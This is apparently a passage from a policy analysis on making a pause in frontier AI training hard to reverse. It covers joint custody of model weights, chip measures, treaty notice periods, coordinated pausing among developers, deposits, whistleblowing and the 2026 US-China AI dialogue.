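A developer could encrypt the weights and split the key between two parties instead of deleting the weights. The simplest way is to combine the key with a random number of the same length, then give the result to one party and the random number to the other. Neither party alone can learn anything about the key, but together they can rebuild it. If the pause proved mistaken, the developer could recover the model the same day.

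Joint custody of a model's weights works only if nobody has kept an unencrypted copy, so the parties would need to arrange it before training began. Under what Al Ramiah and colleagues call model locking, secure chips would encrypt the weights during training and release them only in encrypted form, and several parties might have to approve any decryption. The developer could still test the model on the secure chips, so locking would not by itself stop dangerous use inside the company. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect model locking to take one to five years of research.

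A developer that lost access to a locked model could still retrain it on other chips, so joint custody, like deletion, would delay the developer by at most about three and a half months. For a longer delay, the parties would have to control the chips as well.

### What an added month is worth

The table shows how long each measure would delay a developer that defied the pause, and what would be lost by using it if the pause proved mistaken. The delays for a developer that keeps its chips assume a 10²⁶ FLOP run and 100,000 chips.

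| Measure | Time it adds if the developer defies the pause | Cost if the pause proves mistaken | Can outsiders confirm it? | Ready today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips serve customers | Days at most; no published estimate | Low: revenue continues, training resumes in days | Yes, with auditors inside the company | Yes, within one country |
| Training limits and inspected chips | Little, unless others disable the chips | Years of lost progress if the halt is long; training can resume in days | Large sites yes, small clusters and research with difficulty | Partly |
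| Chips within a rival's reach | Possibly years if the rival destroys them; no published estimate | High: both countries must move or rebuild their data centers | Mostly; monitoring tools are 1 to 2 years away | No |
| Scrapping chips and chip factories | "A decade or more" (Scher and colleagues), much less if research continues | Very high: the world loses existing AI services too | Yes for known chips and factories | Physically yes, politically no |
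| Chip locks | As long as the lock holds; no published estimate | Low: signers can release the chips in hours | Yes, if inspectors also find the unlocked chips | Weak version within a year, strong version in several |
| Deleting weights | Minutes to 3.5 months | 3.5 months and about $140 million | No | Yes |
| Joint custody of weights | Up to 3.5 months | Low: the parties can restore access in a day | Only if it starts before training | No; 1 to 5 years of research |

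The earlier worked decision shows when an added delay is worth accepting. The three-month pause was worth 6(1 − *q*) − 3, where *q* is the chance that the developer resumes despite bad news. Now suppose a measure also makes the developer wait *r* months to resume after good news, which comes 80 percent of the time, and loses 1 unit for each month. The value of the pause becomes

*V* = 6(1 − *q*) − 3 − 0.8*r*

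With no measure and *q* at 60 percent, the pause is worth −0.6. A measure that cuts *q* to 20 percent and adds one month makes it worth 1.0. Deleting the weights adds 3.5 months, so even if it also cut *q* to 20 percent, the pause would be worth −1.0, less than with no measure. A measure that adds more than 3.75 months cannot make this pause worthwhile, even if it guarantees that the developer will heed bad news.

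A larger danger justifies a longer delay. If avoiding the danger were worth 1,000 units instead of 30, the pause would be worth 77 without any measure. A measure that added two years and cut *q* to 20 percent would raise this to about 138. One that added ten years would help only if it cut *q* below 12 percent. Scrapping the world's chips therefore makes sense mainly for people who already expect to need a very long halt, and little sense as part of a trial.

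Strong chip locks would avoid much of this trade-off, because they could lower *q* while keeping *r* close to zero, but they are years from being ready. The designer of a trial pause today could require companies to use their chips for customers, let auditors check that they do, and start fitting locks in case a longer halt is needed.

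## Making a pause legally and financially harder to reverse

Treaties, laws and contracts can make a pause harder to reverse without removing any chips, weights or staff. Governments and companies could use them years before strong chip locks are ready. But they restrain only parties that someone else can punish, such as a company that a court can fine. No court can force the United States or China to keep a treaty.

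### How treaties end

Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties to work out how an agreement to limit AI should end. These treaties mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave, and none lists achievements that would end it.

| Treaty | Notice a state must give | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, after a minimum term of about 14 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
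| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea left in 2003, but many members do not recognize its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody has left |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
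| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States has given notice twice |

Finke gives the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty requires three. A state can also stop complying without formally withdrawing, as Russia did with New START.

Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO cap the compute used in training and later raise the cap in stages. A good condition for raising it would meet four criteria, which Finke ranks in this order:

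1. It tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it without becoming safer.
2. It leaves states enough freedom that they would rather stay than cheat.
3. Everyone can tell when the members have met it.
4. Earlier treaties have used something like it successfully.

No candidate does well on all four. A fixed end date is familiar and easy to check, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer, and developers can spend the last months preparing to resume. Members could instead wait for a long period without AI accidents, but an opponent of AI development could stage one, and a good record under the cap wouldn't show that larger runs are safe. Progress in safety research is a more accurate guide, though governments may disagree with the experts who judge it.

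Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members still could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The members would also have to keep lowering the cap as methods improve. After five years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, a training run at a fixed cap would achieve what takes nearly 8,000 times as much compute today.

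### Does notice help when a restart takes days?

Finke would let a member leave early only because of extraordinary events, and only with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips to match the members and starts building a data center to house the chips, which would take about four months at the fastest pace so far. A member that gave notice on the day construction began could therefore resume training at about the time the outsider's data center was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier legal study.

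This reasoning shows how long a departing member could safely wait, but the remaining members need enough notice to cover their response time minus the departing member's breakout time. If they take six months to respond and the departing member could break out in one month, they need five months' notice. In that case, no single notice period suits everyone, and the members would have to lengthen breakout time by physical means.

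A notice period adds proportionally more warning when breakout is fast. A developer that halted a run just before it finished might need only a month to reach the forbidden capability, so four months' notice would raise its rivals' warning from one month to five. With a breakout time of 6.5 months, the same notice would raise it to 10.5. Rivals that can also restart within days could use the notice period to prepare and resume on the same day the developer does.

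The departing member can also use the notice period to prepare. The United States fired a missile of a type banned by the INF Treaty 16 days after its six months' notice of withdrawal ran out. Inspectors should therefore stay until the last day of the notice period. A notice requirement doesn't help against a state that plans to cheat, because that state won't give notice.

Finke assumes that the members cannot switch off each other's chips. They would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, which matter more to countries that still gain from trading with each other. If one member broke the agreement, the others could also impose sanctions or restart their own programs.

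### Agreements among developers

Companies could also bind one another. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers receive a warning and also stop work on similar models.
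4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. The developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the test for resuming could be stricter than the test that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied evaluations, but they don't specify the thresholds. They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who decides when to resume: each company for itself in a voluntary scheme, the companies together under a contract, a shared auditor, or a regulator with legal authority. They think the shared auditor is the most promising version for now and would eventually like a legal requirement.

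An outside decision-maker is useful because the companies' interests differ. Companies whose models passed will want to resume first. A company that is behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, while the leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its rivals.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to companies agreeing to pause. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and the Sherman Act in the United States prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts might not accept public safety as a defense. Companies might reduce the legal risk by making separate commitments without discussing them, or by having an auditor relay test results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could make pausing a condition of membership. Governments could also grant an exemption, as they have in other industries.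 Alaga and Schuett, who are not competition lawyers, recommend that developers get a legal opinion.

The developers had still not built such a scheme by the summer of 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after incidents they disclosed in July, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their own safeguards. Anthropic has called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

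The companies have made more progress on auditing. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought ARC Evals was the only organization that could serve as a shared auditor. ARC Evals, now called METR, has since examined both OpenAI and Anthropic. But each company still decides for itself when to resume after a pause.

### Licenses, deposits and penalties

A government could require a license for large training runs and suspend all licenses during a pause. Company executives could then no longer legally end the pause on their own, and a company that resumed anyway would face fines. The time needed for a legal restart would depend on who could lift the suspension. A regulator might restore the licenses in a day, while a ban passed by a legislature could take months to repeal.

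That delay would also hold back a developer with a good reason to resume. A ban with a set review date partly solves this problem, because legislators know when they must look at the evidence again. The law should specify whether the ban lapses or continues if they fail to act. Alaga and Schuett warn that legislation is slow, that companies would lobby for weak rules and that regulators might not enforce them. Domestic law does little to reassure a foreign rival, since a government that wants its companies to resume can change the law.

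A deposit avoids the need to collect a fine after the breach. The developer pays money to a third party and loses it if it resumes too early. Suppose early resumption would be worth *G* to the developer, and the chance of being caught is *p*. If the developer would keep the gain even when caught, the deposit must be at least

*S* = *G*/*p*

If discovery would stop the work and wipe out the gain, a smaller deposit is enough:

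*S* = *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*

With a gain of $3 billion and a 60 percent chance of being caught, the deposit would have to be $5 billion in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

| Chance of being caught | Deposit if the developer keeps the gain | Deposit if discovery wipes out the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| 60 percent | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| 90 percent | $3.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

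The required deposit falls fastest when inspectors catch violations both reliably and early. A large deposit puts honest developers at risk. Even a 2 percent chance of wrongly losing $5 billion costs $100 million on average, so companies would probably insist that an independent judge decide whether a deposit is forfeited. The same judge could return the money if the developer had a good reason to resume.

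Deposits can deter a developer from resuming early for ordinary commercial gains, but not for a decisive lead. If early resumption were worth $500 billion and the chance of being caught were 60 percent, the deposit would have to exceed $800 billion. A foreign rival would trust the arrangement more if a bank in a neutral country held the money, because the developer's own government could hand it back.

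Developers could instead write penalties into a contract with each other. Because a company might choose to break the contract and pay, Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties tied to revenue. However, American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the harm it is meant to compensate, and the harm from an early restart is hard to estimate in dollars. A deposit required by statute would be more legally secure.

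Cloud companies could enforce a pause by cutting off customers that broke it. This would not stop a developer that owns its chips, and some cloud companies have mixed motives. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it.

A legislature could also make developers liable for any harm caused by a model they trained in breach of a pause. The people harmed would then enforce the pause by suing. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, so it is weakest against the catastrophes a pause is most needed to prevent.

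### Who decides to resume inside a company

A company could give an outside board a veto over resumption, but the veto would be secure only if the board members' positions were. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. To withstand pressure to resume, board members would need fixed terms and protection from removal by the executives. The shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme would have a similar veto, since developers would promise by contract not to resume without its permission.

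Someone also has to find out if the executives ignore the veto. Alaga and Schuett suggest that employees could report violations to an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. If 50 employees know about a secret restart and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Legal protection against dismissal and lawsuits should make each of them more willing to report, which would reduce the deposit needed. But as AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people need to know about a restart. If only ten know, each with the same 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 percent.

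Whistleblowers also need a clear rule to point to, which is one reason to publish the conditions for resuming in advance. OpenAI said in August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before its largest run, but it didn't say how much, so an employee could hardly have shown that the company resumed too early. Developers may train their models to pass a known test without making them safer. To reduce that risk, they could publish the required standard and name the judge, while the judge keeps the test questions secret.

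### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks but not to limit AI development. After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The first session of the dialogue was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

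In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would use their dialogue to share methods for testing models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. A week later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

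Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

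Xi also called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state media account *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). But Trump spoke against global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither Bessent's account of the meeting nor the Chinese one mentions a limit on AI development. The military pledge concerns how the two countries use AI, so it would not delay a restart of development after a pause.

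Shortly before the September summit, the Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title also warns against counting them out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China is very unlikely to accept limits on its ability to catch up, and that nobody could verify such limits. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* adds that when cheating is hard to detect, a treaty restrains only the side that honors it, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples.

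Outsiders can probably find most large data centers, so "impossible to verify" is too strong for limits on them. The R Street Institute's two examples also differ in how easily violations could be hidden. Battleships were hard to hide and took years to build, so Japan's two years' notice gave its rivals useful warning, and Finke counts the naval treaty as a relative success. Biological weapons work is much easier to conceal. A cap on large data centers is more like the naval treaty, while a ban on research into better training methods would be more like the biological weapons treaty.

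The new contacts between the two governments are the reason for hope. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. During a pause, a government could use the incident channel to give notice of withdrawal, or to explain a suspicious signal before the other side restarted in response. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
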